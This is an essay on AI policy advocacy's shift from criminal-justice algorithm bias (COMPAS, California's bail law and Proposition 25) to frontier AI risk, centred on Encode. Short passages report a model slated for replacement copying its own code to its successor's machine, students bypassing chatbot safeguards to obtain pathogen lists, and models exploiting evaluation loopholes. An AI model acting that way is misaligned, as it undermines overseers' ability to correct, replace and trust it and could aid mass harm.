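# The shift in AI policy advocacy from criminal-justice bias to frontier AI risk

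## Which harms and which risks are at issue?

Since 2020 some artificial intelligence (AI) advocacy organisations have changed their main subject. They began with software that courts, police forces and employers use to make decisions about individuals, and evidence that it treats some racial and other groups unfairly. They now work mainly on the dangers of the most capable AI models, which include help with weapons or cyberattacks and a loss of human control. The clearest case is Encode, an American group that started in 2020 as a campaign against Proposition 25, a California ballot measure on bail algorithms, and now sponsors laws on advanced AI. Some people in AI policy see the change as a sensible response to the technology. Others object that it takes attention from people whom algorithms already harm. Much of their disagreement is about what the two kinds of harm are and how people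 learn of them.

### Two families of concern

A well-known pair of cases illustrates the concern with which these organisations began. *Machine Bias*, a ProPublica news investigation from May 2016, compared two people arrested for petty theft in Broward County, Florida. Brisha Borden, a black teenager, received a high score for the risk of committing further crimes. Vernon Prater, an older white man, received a low one. Two years later Borden had faced no new charges, while Prater was serving an eight-year sentence for breaking into a warehouse and stealing thousands of dollars' worth of electronics. One such pair proves very little, since any imperfect predictor will produce some. The main evidence for ProPublica's claim of bias is its statistics for thousands of defendants.

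Discrimination of this sort is an immediate harm, meaning damage that AI systems already in use do to people. Wrongful arrest and loss of privacy are others. The software involved is usually an automated decision system, which makes or materially influences decisions about individuals, such as those on bail, hiring or credit. Algorithmic discrimination occurs when such a system leads to unjustified worse treatment of a legally protected group. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for a legislative hearing, lists many examples. In 2015, for instance, Amazon abandoned an automated hiring system that had excluded women from the pool of acceptable candidates. Its developers had trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men.

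The same background paper also describes quite different cases. In a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which researchers wrote up in 2023, students tested whether chatbots could help people without specialised training make a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. Within an hour the students had bypassed the chatbots' safeguards and obtained a list of four candidate pathogens, with protocols for producing them. Nobody made a pathogen, and a protocol alone is not a weapon. In another experiment, a model due for replacement copied its own code onto the computer intended for its successor. This was also in a research setting, and the models in both tests are now several generations old.

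These are worries about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The category changes as new models are released. The Committee's examples in May 2025 included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.0, which newer models have since displaced. Catastrophic risk is the chance that frontier AI contributes to mass death or very large damage, for example through weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 listed mass casualties and at least $500 million in damage as examples of "critical harm". Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Existential risk is narrower and covers only human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An attack that killed a million people would be catastrophic but not existential, so someone who thinks extinction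 is far-fetched may still take catastrophic risk seriously.

These concerns have produced two research and policy communities: AI ethics, which focuses on harms to people from systems in use, and AI safety, which focuses on misalignment (a mismatch between what a system pursues and what people intend), misuse and catastrophic risk. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), AI ethics grew out of the study of how algorithms affect society and gained momentum once systems in use began to cause visible, documented harms. AI safety drew on safety engineering and on the writings of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky about existential risk from machines with general intelligence. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within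 one community. Most of these researchers have never lobbied a legislature, so the finding may not apply to policy advocates, and it does not establish that the problems are separate.

Immediate harms and catastrophic risks are not always distinct, because "immediate" describes when a harm happens and "catastrophic" describes how large it is. Frontier models can already produce fraudulent voice recordings and sexual images of real people, which are immediate harms from the newest systems. The first *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by about a hundred experts published in January 2025, listed bias as a malfunction of general-purpose AI, in the same category as loss of control. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), left bias out. It covered only "emerging risks" that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and noted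 that this made its scope narrower than before. The boundary is therefore partly an editorial decision, and it changed within thirteen months.

AI ethics and AI safety also both study failures that occur when developers optimise a measurable stand-in for what they want. One of the Committee's examples, from the ethics literature, is a health-care system that gave black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. Hospitals had historically spent less on the black patients, and the system's predictions reproduced that pattern. Another, from the safety literature, is a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by driving in circles and collecting points, because its designers had rewarded points rather than finishing the race. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), an analysis of 3,555 papers, likewise identifies several research problems that the communities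 share, though it describes ethics as concerned with injustice and tangible harm and safety as mainly anticipatory.

### How a pretrial risk assessment tool works

A pretrial risk assessment tool is a scoring system that estimates whether an arrested person will miss court or face a new arrest if a judge releases them before trial. Most such tools are simple by the standards of modern AI. The Public Safety Assessment is a convenient one to look at because its inputs and scoring rules are public. APPR's *How the PSA Works* (the initials stand for Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, an initiative that helps courts use the tool) lists nine inputs:

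- age at the current arrest
- whether the current offence is violent
- any charge already pending at the time of the arrest
- a prior misdemeanour conviction
- a prior felony conviction
- a prior violent conviction
- a failure to appear in court in the past two years
- an older failure to appear
- a prior sentence to incarceration

Race is not on the list, but most of the inputs record what police and courts have already done to a person, so any past unevenness in arrests or convictions can affect the score.

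Software then adds up points in three tallies. Four factors count towards the risk of missing court, seven towards any new arrest and five towards a new violent arrest. Each factor's points depend on how strongly it is related to the outcome. A pending charge counts in all three tallies, for example, while age at arrest counts towards a new arrest but not a missed hearing. The totals for missing court and any new arrest are converted to scores from 1 to 6, where lower scores mean lower risk. The total for violent arrest determines whether the person receives a "violence flag". Researchers used 750,000 cases to develop the tool and 500,000 to validate it.

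The judge receives these results with a Release Conditions Matrix, a table in which local officials have matched combinations of scores with levels of supervision. The judge may depart from the table. APPR's *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment* stresses that the table is for choosing conditions once a judge has decided on release, not for choosing between release and jail. The table should therefore have no cell marked "detention". Local officials also should not colour the high-score cells red, because the vast majority of people, even those with the highest scores, are more likely to succeed on release than to fail.

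"High risk" here means at higher risk than other defendants, so it can describe a person who will probably appear in court and stay out of trouble. The effect of a score depends largely on whether courts use it as the tool's designers intend, and some courts have used other tools in the way that APPR's guidance rules out.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Officials in Broward County used COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool from Northpointe (now Equivant), mainly to decide whether to release or detain defendants before trial. COMPAS uses answers to 137 questions, which come from defendants or their criminal records. Its recidivism score rates the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Northpointe treated the exact calculation as a trade secret, so defendants could not check it.

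ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method behind the 2016 investigation. The reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these people by name and date of birth with court and jail records up to April 2016. They used 7,214 defendants to compare errors. They counted people as reoffenders if they were arrested again within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing court, and treated both medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending.

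Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score (a false positive). Among those who were arrested again, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black people. The disparity remained when the reporters counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending, with black defendants three times as likely as white defendants to be false positives.

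Northpointe replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong test. It argued that a judge looking at a score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and that the tool treated the groups about equally on that measure. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. ProPublica had also published these figures. Separately, the criminologists Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp found that COMPAS was well calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score were equally likely to be arrested again, whatever their race.

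No one reported a mistake in the data for three years, until Barenstein (2019) noticed one in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. Among people with less than two years of follow-up, the reporters had correctly dropped those with no new arrest but had kept those with one, so the file held 998 too many reoffenders. Removing them lowers both the overall share of people who reoffend and the share among those flagged. It does not change the false positive rates, which are calculated only from people with no new arrest.

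| | Black defendants, original | Black defendants, corrected | White defendants, original | White defendants, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Flagged, among people with no new arrest | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among people with a new arrest | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
| New arrest, among flagged people | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

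The correction somewhat weakens both sides' cases. ProPublica's central finding survives, but nearly half of the people COMPAS flagged did not reoffend, a considerably higher share than the original data suggested. Northpointe's claim of equality is also weaker, since the gap grew from four points to six. If that gap disadvantages anyone, it is white defendants, whose medium and high scores were more often wrong.

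### Why both sides could be right

ProPublica calculated what share of the people who did not reoffend had a bad score, while Northpointe calculated what share of the people with a bad score reoffended. A tool can therefore be fair by Northpointe's standard and unfair by ProPublica's.

In a hypothetical example, a tool flags people as likely to reoffend in two groups of 1,000. In group A 50% reoffend, and in group B 30% do. The tool flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend.

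| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60%) | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged people who do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| All people who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = about 17% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the tool identifies the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet a person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. The calculation does not include race or anything like it. The whole difference arises because group A has more reoffenders, which leads to more flags and so more mistaken flags, spread over fewer people who will not reoffend.

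Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, and p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. The formula follows from these definitions. In a group of N people, pN reoffend and the tool correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. Dividing the number of mistaken flags by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate. In the example, the last two factors in the formula are 0.4/0.6 and 0.6 for both groups, while p/(1 − p) is 1 for group A and 3/7 for group B, so the false positive rates are 40% and 17%.

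If the base rates differ and a flag is equally reliable in both groups, the rates of both kinds of error therefore cannot be equal across the groups, unless the tool makes no mistaken flags. One could hold group A's false positive rate down to 17% and keep its flags 60% reliable, but the tool would then find only about 26% of group A's reoffenders. For COMPAS, Chouldechova calculates that the same adjustment would mean missing about 70% of black reoffenders. Alternatively, one could set a higher cut-off for one group, though a flag would then mean different things for the two groups. Chouldechova thinks this may be preferable in some cases.

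*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores in general. It considers three fairness conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups among people who reoffend, and equal average scores across groups among those who do not. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and even satisfying them approximately requires something close to one of those situations. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so abolishing the software would not remove the conflict for a judge who estimates risk from experience.

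The false positive gap can still cause harm. Chouldechova shows that if a high score brings a harsher penalty, then among people who do not reoffend, the group with the higher false positive rate is treated more harshly on average, and the difference in treatment is proportional to the gap. Criminal history does not explain the whole gap. After adjustment for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds of a medium or high score were still 1.72 times as high for a black defendant who did not reoffend as for a comparable white defendant.

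A more basic objection is that the base rates measure arrests, while courts care about crime. Chouldechova cites federal statistics showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many offenders never enter the data. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and a score perfectly calibrated to arrests will reproduce it. The theorem is still true in that case, but it is no longer an excuse for the tool. It also doesn't settle whether a county should prefer equal reliability or equal error rates, or refuse to score people at all, which is a moral and political decision.

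### Measured harm and inferred risk

The COMPAS dispute was bitter, but the two sides agreed on many of the facts. The scores and later arrests of real people were in public records, and both sides computed their figures from the same file. An outsider could find an error in that file years later and say precisely which conclusions it changed. Investigators measure bias in an automated decision system on people it has already affected, even if they disagree about which measure counts.

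There is no comparable record for catastrophic risk, so researchers have to infer it from what models can do, how they behave in tests, and much smaller incidents. This evidence has grown. In May 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the risks of frontier models as "for the moment, speculative and remote". By February 2026 Bengio and colleagues were reporting that some emerging risks had already led to documented harms, and that criminals and state-associated groups were using AI tools in cyber operations. Several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons.

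"Could not rule out" is a weaker finding than a false positive rate of 45%. Inferring the risk of a mass-casualty attack from a successful test also requires assumptions about the attacker's skill, materials and luck that no test of a model can verify. Bengio and colleagues warn that developers may also miss a dangerous capability before release, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

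Bengio and colleagues call the resulting difficulty an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to severe harm. Lawmakers who deal with bail algorithms face a milder version. They can order a county to publish its scores and outcomes, choose a measure of fairness and require corrections, although the people whom the tool misjudged in the meantime will already have been harmed. Waiting for outcome data on a catastrophe may mean waiting until it has happened, so rules to prevent one must rest on test results and smaller incidents whose meaning experts still dispute.

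## How did Encode move from bail algorithms to frontier AI?

Encode changed in two steps. In 2023 it added catastrophic risk to its programme on biased algorithms and surveillance, and promised to work on both. By 2026 its home page no longer mentioned biased algorithms, and a small professional staff had replaced its network of student volunteers. Sneha Revanur, who founded the group at 15, says using ChatGPT changed her mind about AI. Her account fits the first step well but leaves much of the second unexplained.

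### The bail law and the referendum

Under cash bail, an arrested person can pay to go free until trial, and someone who cannot pay stays in jail. In December 2016, California legislators introduced Senate Bill 10 (SB 10) to end the practice. The first version would have required the release of most people charged with nonviolent crimes, according to *California Could End Cash Bail. But is This Alternative Any Better?* (White, 2020). It would also have created independent agencies to recommend release conditions and help people return to court. Human Rights Watch, the American Civil Liberties Union's Southern California branch and other reform groups supported this version.

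Robert Hertzberg and Rob Bonta then rewrote their bill. The final version required every county to adopt a pretrial risk assessment tool. Judges would consider the tool's score but could override it. Several early supporters withdrew their support. Governor Jerry Brown signed the law in August 2018.

*Proposition 25 Would End Cash Bail*, a report by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, says that under the new system most people arrested for misdemeanours would have been released automatically, while people accused of violent felonies would generally have stayed in jail. People accused of lesser felonies would have gone before a judge, who could detain them or set conditions such as drug treatment or a weekly meeting with a probation officer. The risk-assessment tools would have mattered most for this group, because the judge would have relied partly on the risk score.

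None of this happened, because the bail industry collected enough signatures to force a referendum, which suspended the law until voters decided on it in November 2020. The referendum was Proposition 25, and a "yes" vote was to let SB 10 take effect, while a "no" vote was to cancel it.

Supporters argued that bail jails people for being poor. Their *Argument in Favor of Proposition 25*, in the California Secretary of State's official voter guide, said that about 46,000 Californians were in jail awaiting trial or sentencing because they could not afford bail. No official agency checked that figure. The reform group Californians for Safety and Justice also cited a Public Policy Institute of California study, which found that more than 142,000 people a year would spend less time in jail. White reported that the campaign received $5 million from John Arnold, a former energy trader whose philanthropic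 organisation had developed risk assessment software, and $6 million from entities linked to Steve Ballmer, the former head of Microsoft, and his wife Connie.

The bail industry paid for the campaign against the law, and many police and prosecutors' groups joined it because they thought the law would release dangerous people. Civil-rights groups opposed the law for nearly the opposite reason. John Raphling of Human Rights Watch, who called the bail industry "a parasite", expected the new system to jail more people. He had found that judges who overrode a risk score overwhelmingly did so to keep someone locked up. He and the California branch of the NAACP also objected that the risk-scoring tools would be biased, in Raphling's view because arrests partly reflect police decisions.

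Tanja Heitman, the chief probation officer of Santa Barbara County, told KQED that the tools could reduce bias instead. In her county's juvenile system, police were 2.6 times as likely to arrest young people of colour as white ones, but after officials used a risk assessment, the two groups were released at identical rates. This is some evidence for her view, but it covers only one county's juvenile cases, and equal release rates do not guarantee equal error rates. Raphling noted that probation departments stood to gain money and power from the law.

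Reformers on both sides of Proposition 25 shared many of these worries about the tools. They disagreed mainly about whether a flawed replacement would be easier to improve than the existing system. Sam Lewis of the Anti-Recidivism Coalition, which supported the measure, told White he would rather have no assessment tool. He backed the measure because he thought that if it failed, cash bail would not end in his lifetime. Raphling feared that if it passed, California would be stuck with the new system for a generation.

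Voters rejected the measure, with 56% against, according to *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020), a notice from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group. The result kept cash bail in place, so people too poor to pay it were no better off. Opponents had stopped the state from making risk tools compulsory everywhere, but the vote did not remove the tools that parts of California already used.

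### The student campaign

Revanur was a high-school student in San Jose when she read about SB 10 and found ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS. A profile in the college newspaper The Williams Record, *Sneha Revanur ’26, founder of Encode Justice, advocates for youth voice*, recounts that she saw few young people in the campaign against Proposition 25. In July 2020 she started her own group, Encode Justice. Mic's *These young activists are battling all-knowing tech* describes its first campaign, in which she and 15 other teenagers published opinion articles, organised phone banks and held events about the risk tools.

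Their case relied on COMPAS's error rates from one Florida county, but SB 10 would have let each California county choose its own tool, so those rates might not have applied. The objection about uneven policing depended less on which tool a county chose.

The students probably did not decide the result. Encode Justice later said on its website that it "helped defeat" the measure by 13 points alongside other groups. The bail industry had also spent millions to defeat it, and 16 teenagers are unlikely to account for a margin that large. The campaign's more lasting effect was an organisation whose members wanted to continue. Revanur told Mic that after the vote she saw the same problem in health care, employment and voting rights.

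Over the next year, Encode worked almost entirely on immediate harms. In June 2021, The Star's *'Adults have failed'* reported that the group was taking on software that monitors students during exams and systems that try to predict which students will be violent. Metz's CNN article *These high school students are fighting for ethical AI* reported that by September its members, nearly all still in high school, were lobbying legislators and running online seminars about facial recognition.

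One member, Damilola Awofisayo, had missed the first week of a summer camp because facial recognition software matched her name to someone else's picture. The students wanted a federal ban on government use of facial recognition, not more accurate software, because they believed even a perfect system would violate people's privacy. Revanur told Mic that such algorithms "are dangerous when they're accurate, and they're dangerous when they're not." So she was already concerned about capable AI in 2021, at least when governments used it to watch people.

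### What Encode said it was for

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during Revanur's first year at Williams College. On 1 May 2023 she organised a letter from ten youth organisations to congressional leaders and the White House science office. The signatories asked for more young people on AI oversight boards and for better technical knowledge in government. Neither request was about catastrophic risk, but the letter gives the earliest clear date for Encode's change, because Revanur told Politico that it marked a pivot and that Encode had been "somewhat skeptical about the risks of generative AI".

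Encode Justice stated its new position much more explicitly that autumn in *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), a joint open letter with the Future of Life Institute to eight members of Congress, dated 25 October. The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that in March had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The two groups asked for a federal licensing system covering general-purpose AI and high-risk uses of narrower systems. Independent evaluators would test systems for bias and discrimination, as well as for loss of control and the ability to help with weapons of mass destruction. Before releasing an advanced system, a developer would have to show that it was fair and safe and that its benefits outweighed its risks.

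The signatories rejected the "false choice" between present harms and future catastrophe, and Encode said it would not abandon its work on existing harms. The licensing proposal made that promise somewhat more concrete, because one regulator would have dealt with both kinds of harm. But Congress would have had to create that regulator, and Encode's later successes were on narrower laws.

*AI 2030*, a platform published by Revanur, Gandhi and colleagues in May 2024, listed 22 demands. Four were about rights and discrimination, including public impact assessments, independent audits and a way for people to seek redress when a system violates their rights. Two concerned autonomous weapons. The others included a global authority to limit the most dangerous capabilities and national laws to track the training of foundation models (large general-purpose models), evaluate the most advanced systems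 and make negligent developers liable. The signatories included Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher; Maya Wiley, who leads a civil-rights coalition; and Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, computer scientists known for warning about losing control of AI.

The platform discussed wrongful arrests and biased policing as part of the problem, but none of its 22 demands was specifically about courts, police or bail. Criminal justice had become one example of a wider issue. Encode's leaders also talked about harms other than catastrophe. In *What Gen Z wants from AI policymakers* (Quach, 2024), Adam Billen, then Encode's policy director, began with deepfakes and disinformation when asked what worried young people most. Revanur talked about teenagers who turned to chatbots instead of friends or therapists.

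The shift was clearer in the group's legislative work. In 2024 Encode cosponsored SB 1047, a California frontier AI bill that the governor vetoed. It then cosponsored the bill's successor, SB 53, which became law in 2025, and supported frontier AI laws in New York and Illinois. On its home page in 2026, Encode describes itself as "a small advocacy team" and warns that AI could enable bioweapons, hurt children, erode liberty or escape human control. It lists eight recent wins, none of them about bail, policing or hiring. They include the state laws and a federal policy that only the president, through positive human action, can launch nuclear weapons.

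| Date | Size | Biased algorithms among its concerns? | Catastrophic risk among its concerns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 (Mic) | 250 members | Yes, the main subject | No |
| October 2023 (letter with the Future of Life Institute) | Nearly 900 members | Yes | Yes |
| May 2024 (Revanur and colleagues) | 1,000 members | Yes | Yes |
| 2026 (Encode's home page) | 10 staff | No | Yes |

Encode's descriptions of its own past are not always reliable. Its 2024 website listed "potential catastrophic risk" among the problems that led the group to continue after the 2020 vote. The 2021 news reports mention no such concern, and in May 2023 Revanur said the group had been sceptical until recently. The website's account of the founding seems to include an interest that developed later.

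### Revanur's account of her change of mind

Revanur gave her fullest explanation in a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that focuses on risks from advanced AI. She said that in 2020 she thought politicians were paying too little attention to AI and that society would gradually hand over more authority to it. Criminal justice was her main example. She expected the danger to come from systems that were not good enough, because people would overestimate them and defer to their biased or unreliable judgements for the sake of efficiency.

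She now has the opposite worry, that society underestimates what AI can do and is not preparing for it. Friends had tried to persuade her of this while she was campaigning on AI, but had little success. She described her former self as "a capabilities sceptic". After ChatGPT came out, she used language models every day and felt humbled by how wrong she had been. She concluded that to avoid being surprised again, she would have to extrapolate much further from current systems than felt comfortable.

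The two fears are compatible. A court can trust a crude score too much while a legislature fails to prepare for a far more capable model, and in both cases people hand over decisions without understanding the system. This connection helps explain how someone could move between the subjects without feeling that she had changed causes. But she could learn from ChatGPT only that AI was more capable than she had thought. Her view on whether such systems might escape human control depends on the extrapolation she describes.

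Her earlier accounts differ a little. In May 2023 she told Politico that the turning point was a *New York Times* article from that February about a manipulative chatbot. In TIME's September 2023 profile, *Sneha Revanur*, she described how her college friends had begun to use ChatGPT for everything from emails to breakup texts. Reading about a chatbot that behaves badly is a different experience from being impressed by one that works, but all of this could have happened within a few months, and the accounts agree on the period. The 2023 interviews are the better evidence for when she changed her mind because she gave them soon afterwards.

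The 2026 version also overstates the contrast. She now remembers fearing mainly that AI would not be good enough, but in 2021 she was already saying that accurate algorithms were dangerous too. She seems to have changed her mind about how capable AI would become and how much harm it could do without a government or company directing it.

### From volunteers to lobbyists

At its height, Encode Justice had, by its own count, more than 50 autonomous chapters. It said it had reached over 20,000 students with workshops and contributed to local limits on surveillance in Minneapolis, New Orleans and Seattle. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that the chapter structure was hard to turn into political results. Unpaid high-school and college students could flood a congressional office with calls, but organising them took too much effort for what it achieved.

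She also came to doubt that the group could speak for anyone else. People's views on AI are diverse and often vague, she said, and she did not want to claim support that might not exist. Earlier, *AI 2030*, by Revanur and colleagues, had said that Encode's thousand members represented "millions of young people across the globe". Encode now brings in groups with settled positions, such as child-safety organisations and mothers who blame AI companions for their children's deaths, and lets them speak for themselves.

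A professional staff also suits the way California makes laws. An organisation that cosponsors a bill there can help negotiate its text, which requires people who know the subject and are available at short notice. Revanur believes Encode's presence in the negotiations ensured that SB 53 still covered models that companies use only internally. She is describing her own group's success, but the claim is specific, and a student phone bank could hardly have achieved the same result. Seven of the ten people on Encode's staff page are now based in Washington, where regular meetings with congressional staff would be more useful than a network of local chapters.

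The interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, suggested that a grassroots movement might now do better because the public had become so angry about AI. Revanur replied that such a network is hard to build and to represent honestly. She did not say what happened to the local work on surveillance, which had depended on the chapters.

Encode still does some work on immediate harms. It supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law against sharing sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent, and it works with allies on child-safety bills. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, checks those bills for threats to free speech before Encode endorses them. Revanur also looks for political candidates who have plans for job losses and child safety as well as catastrophic risk. But these harms come largely from chatbots and image generators, so they are more closely related to frontier companies' products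 than a county's bail algorithm is.

They are also easier for a mixed coalition to support. Encode works with religious and family-oriented conservatives, musicians and actors to stop Congress from overriding state AI laws, and President Trump signed the deepfake law. Racial bias in bail decisions would probably divide those partners more than sexual images or children's safety do. Revanur does not give this as a reason for the change, so it is an inference from Encode's choice of allies.

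### Belief, money and opportunity

Funding is the obvious alternative explanation for the shift. In May 2023 Encode's main source of money was the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. That February the network had helped launch a fund for young people working on technology (Omidyar Network, *First of Its Kind Fund to Power Youth Leadership in Responsible Technology*, 2023). Encode now lists that fund among its supporters, along with the Archewell, Heising-Simons and We Are Family foundations, America's Promise Alliance, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It says it takes nothing from corporations, foreign governments or executives at leading AI companies.

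The last two donors on the list are closely associated with work on catastrophic risk, and their known grants came after the pivot. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Grants* lists Encode among that year's awards, and the institute published the amount, $250,000, in February 2025. In the second half of 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) recommended $50,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor. That recommendation came from the fund's freedom panel and from an average of all the advisers' views, while its main and fairness panels recommended nothing for Encode. A year later the fund recommended $516,000, about ten times as much.

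These grants therefore cannot have paid for the change that Revanur announced in May 2023. The joint letter with the Future of Life Institute also came before that institute's grant. The hope of future funding could still have influenced her, and published grant lists may omit private gifts. But donors also look for organisations that already agree with them, so a grant to a group that has just adopted a donor's cause is weak evidence that the donor caused the change.

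Encode apparently kept some of its original support as its legislative work shifted to frontier AI. The Susan Crown Exchange, another backer of the youth technology fund, listed Encode as a renewed grantee after Encode had dropped "Justice" from its name, and still described it as fighting for human rights and justice in AI.

Political opportunity is harder to separate from belief because ChatGPT affected both. It impressed Revanur and made lawmakers want to hear about advanced AI. In July 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris invited Revanur to a White House roundtable. The invitation did not start the pivot, which came earlier, but it would have encouraged her to continue. By October, two senators had proposed a licensing system and Congress was considering broad legislation. Revanur would have made much the same statements that year whether she had sincerely changed her mind or was following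 the attention.

Revanur's change of mind explains why frontier AI joined the programme, but does not by itself explain why biased algorithms later dropped out of Encode's public description of its work. She already took catastrophic risk seriously in October 2023 and May 2024, and both times her group also asked for action on discrimination. Between then and 2026, Encode gained larger grants, a paid staff, a role in writing California bills and new allies. In late 2024 its grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund still went through another charity, the March On Foundation, while the 2025 grant went directly to a new Encode AI Corporation. The timing suggests that money and opportunity mattered more in this later change, probably because they determined which parts of a broad programme a small team could pursue.

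The dates cannot rule out a stronger version of the belief explanation, in which Revanur would have narrowed the programme even with unlimited funds because she thought a catastrophe might be only a few years away. Models improved quickly after 2024, and she told 80,000 Hours that her team was "working against the clock".

Revanur knows best what she remembers thinking, but she cannot establish from memory why her colleagues agreed, why donors chose Encode, or what the group would have done if the only large grants available had been for work on courts and policing. Qureshi did not ask her how Encode's own funding had changed. Grant applications and budgets from 2024 and 2025 would be better evidence, especially if they showed whether Encode had tried and failed to get money for work on discrimination.

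## Did other organisations make the same move?

Mostly they did not. Of five other American organisations that work, or once worked, on algorithmic discrimination, only the Partnership on AI has replaced it with other subjects, mainly AI agents (systems that take actions for their users) and other commercial products. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) has taken up frontier AI alongside discrimination, and the AI Now Institute has turned to the power of AI companies. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and EPIC, the privacy group, still campaign on discrimination. None of the five has moved as far towards catastrophic risk as Encode.

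### The same bail law

Most of these organisations worked on SB 10, the California bail law that Encode's founder set out to defeat, so they are a reasonable comparison. In December 2018 the Leadership Conference, AI Now, a research group called Upturn and four other bodies commented on draft court rules for the new law. A 2019 report by the Partnership on AI quotes their main objection, which more accurate data would not resolve. A risk tool can show only that a defendant resembles people who, as a group, are more likely to miss court or be arrested again. But before jailing someone, a court must decide whether detention is the only reasonable way to bring this particular person back to court or protect the public.

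In a separate statement, 115 civil-rights and technology organisations argued that courts should detain people before trial only after a hearing on the evidence. EPIC published its own report on pretrial tools, *Liberty at Risk*, shortly before the result of the 2020 referendum.

These groups were therefore making Encode's first argument before Encode existed, and they also saw ChatGPT arrive in late 2022. If its release had been enough to turn critics of bail algorithms into campaigners on catastrophic risk, several of them should have changed as Encode did.

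### From bail tools to AI agents

The Partnership on AI comes closest to Encode's path. It is a nonprofit that technology companies, civil-society groups and academic institutions set up, and it had more than 80 members in 2019. In April of that year, it published a report on risk assessment tools, prompted by SB 10. The report was among the organisation's first public actions, according to VentureBeat's article from the time, *Partnership on AI*. Alice Xiang, a researcher at the organisation, told VentureBeat that it had chosen criminal justice deliberately.

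An overwhelming majority of the experts whom the Partnership consulted thought existing tools were not ready to help decide whether to detain someone without an individual hearing. They disagreed about whether better tools ever could be. Eckersley, who helped convene the group, recalls in *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* that it still agreed on a set of requirements for any such system. Even Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that had promoted the tools, accepted the principles in its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI's Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019).

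The report also discussed what a county should compare a tool with. The options were perfect fairness, the fairest tool that the available data allow, the existing judges and procedures, and other reforms. Most participants preferred to compare it with other reforms. A tool might predict better than judges do and still be a poor choice if another reform would achieve the same result more cheaply or with less risk to civil rights.

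Little of this appears in the organisation's current programme. In November 2026 the Partnership on AI featured six resources on its home page. Two were about monitoring agents, and the others covered assurance (independent checks on AI systems), the release of foundation models, synthetic media and the sharing of AI's economic benefits. Its *Six AI Governance Priorities for 2026* lists agents, documentation, international coordination, human voice in an information system full of AI content, the workforce, and national control over AI. It does not mention courts or catastrophic risk.

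The organisation also changed its menu of programmes. The version still in use in September 2025 included "Inclusive Research & Design", but the 2026 version does not. Both list AI safety. Staff may have moved the inclusive research work into another programme rather than ended it.

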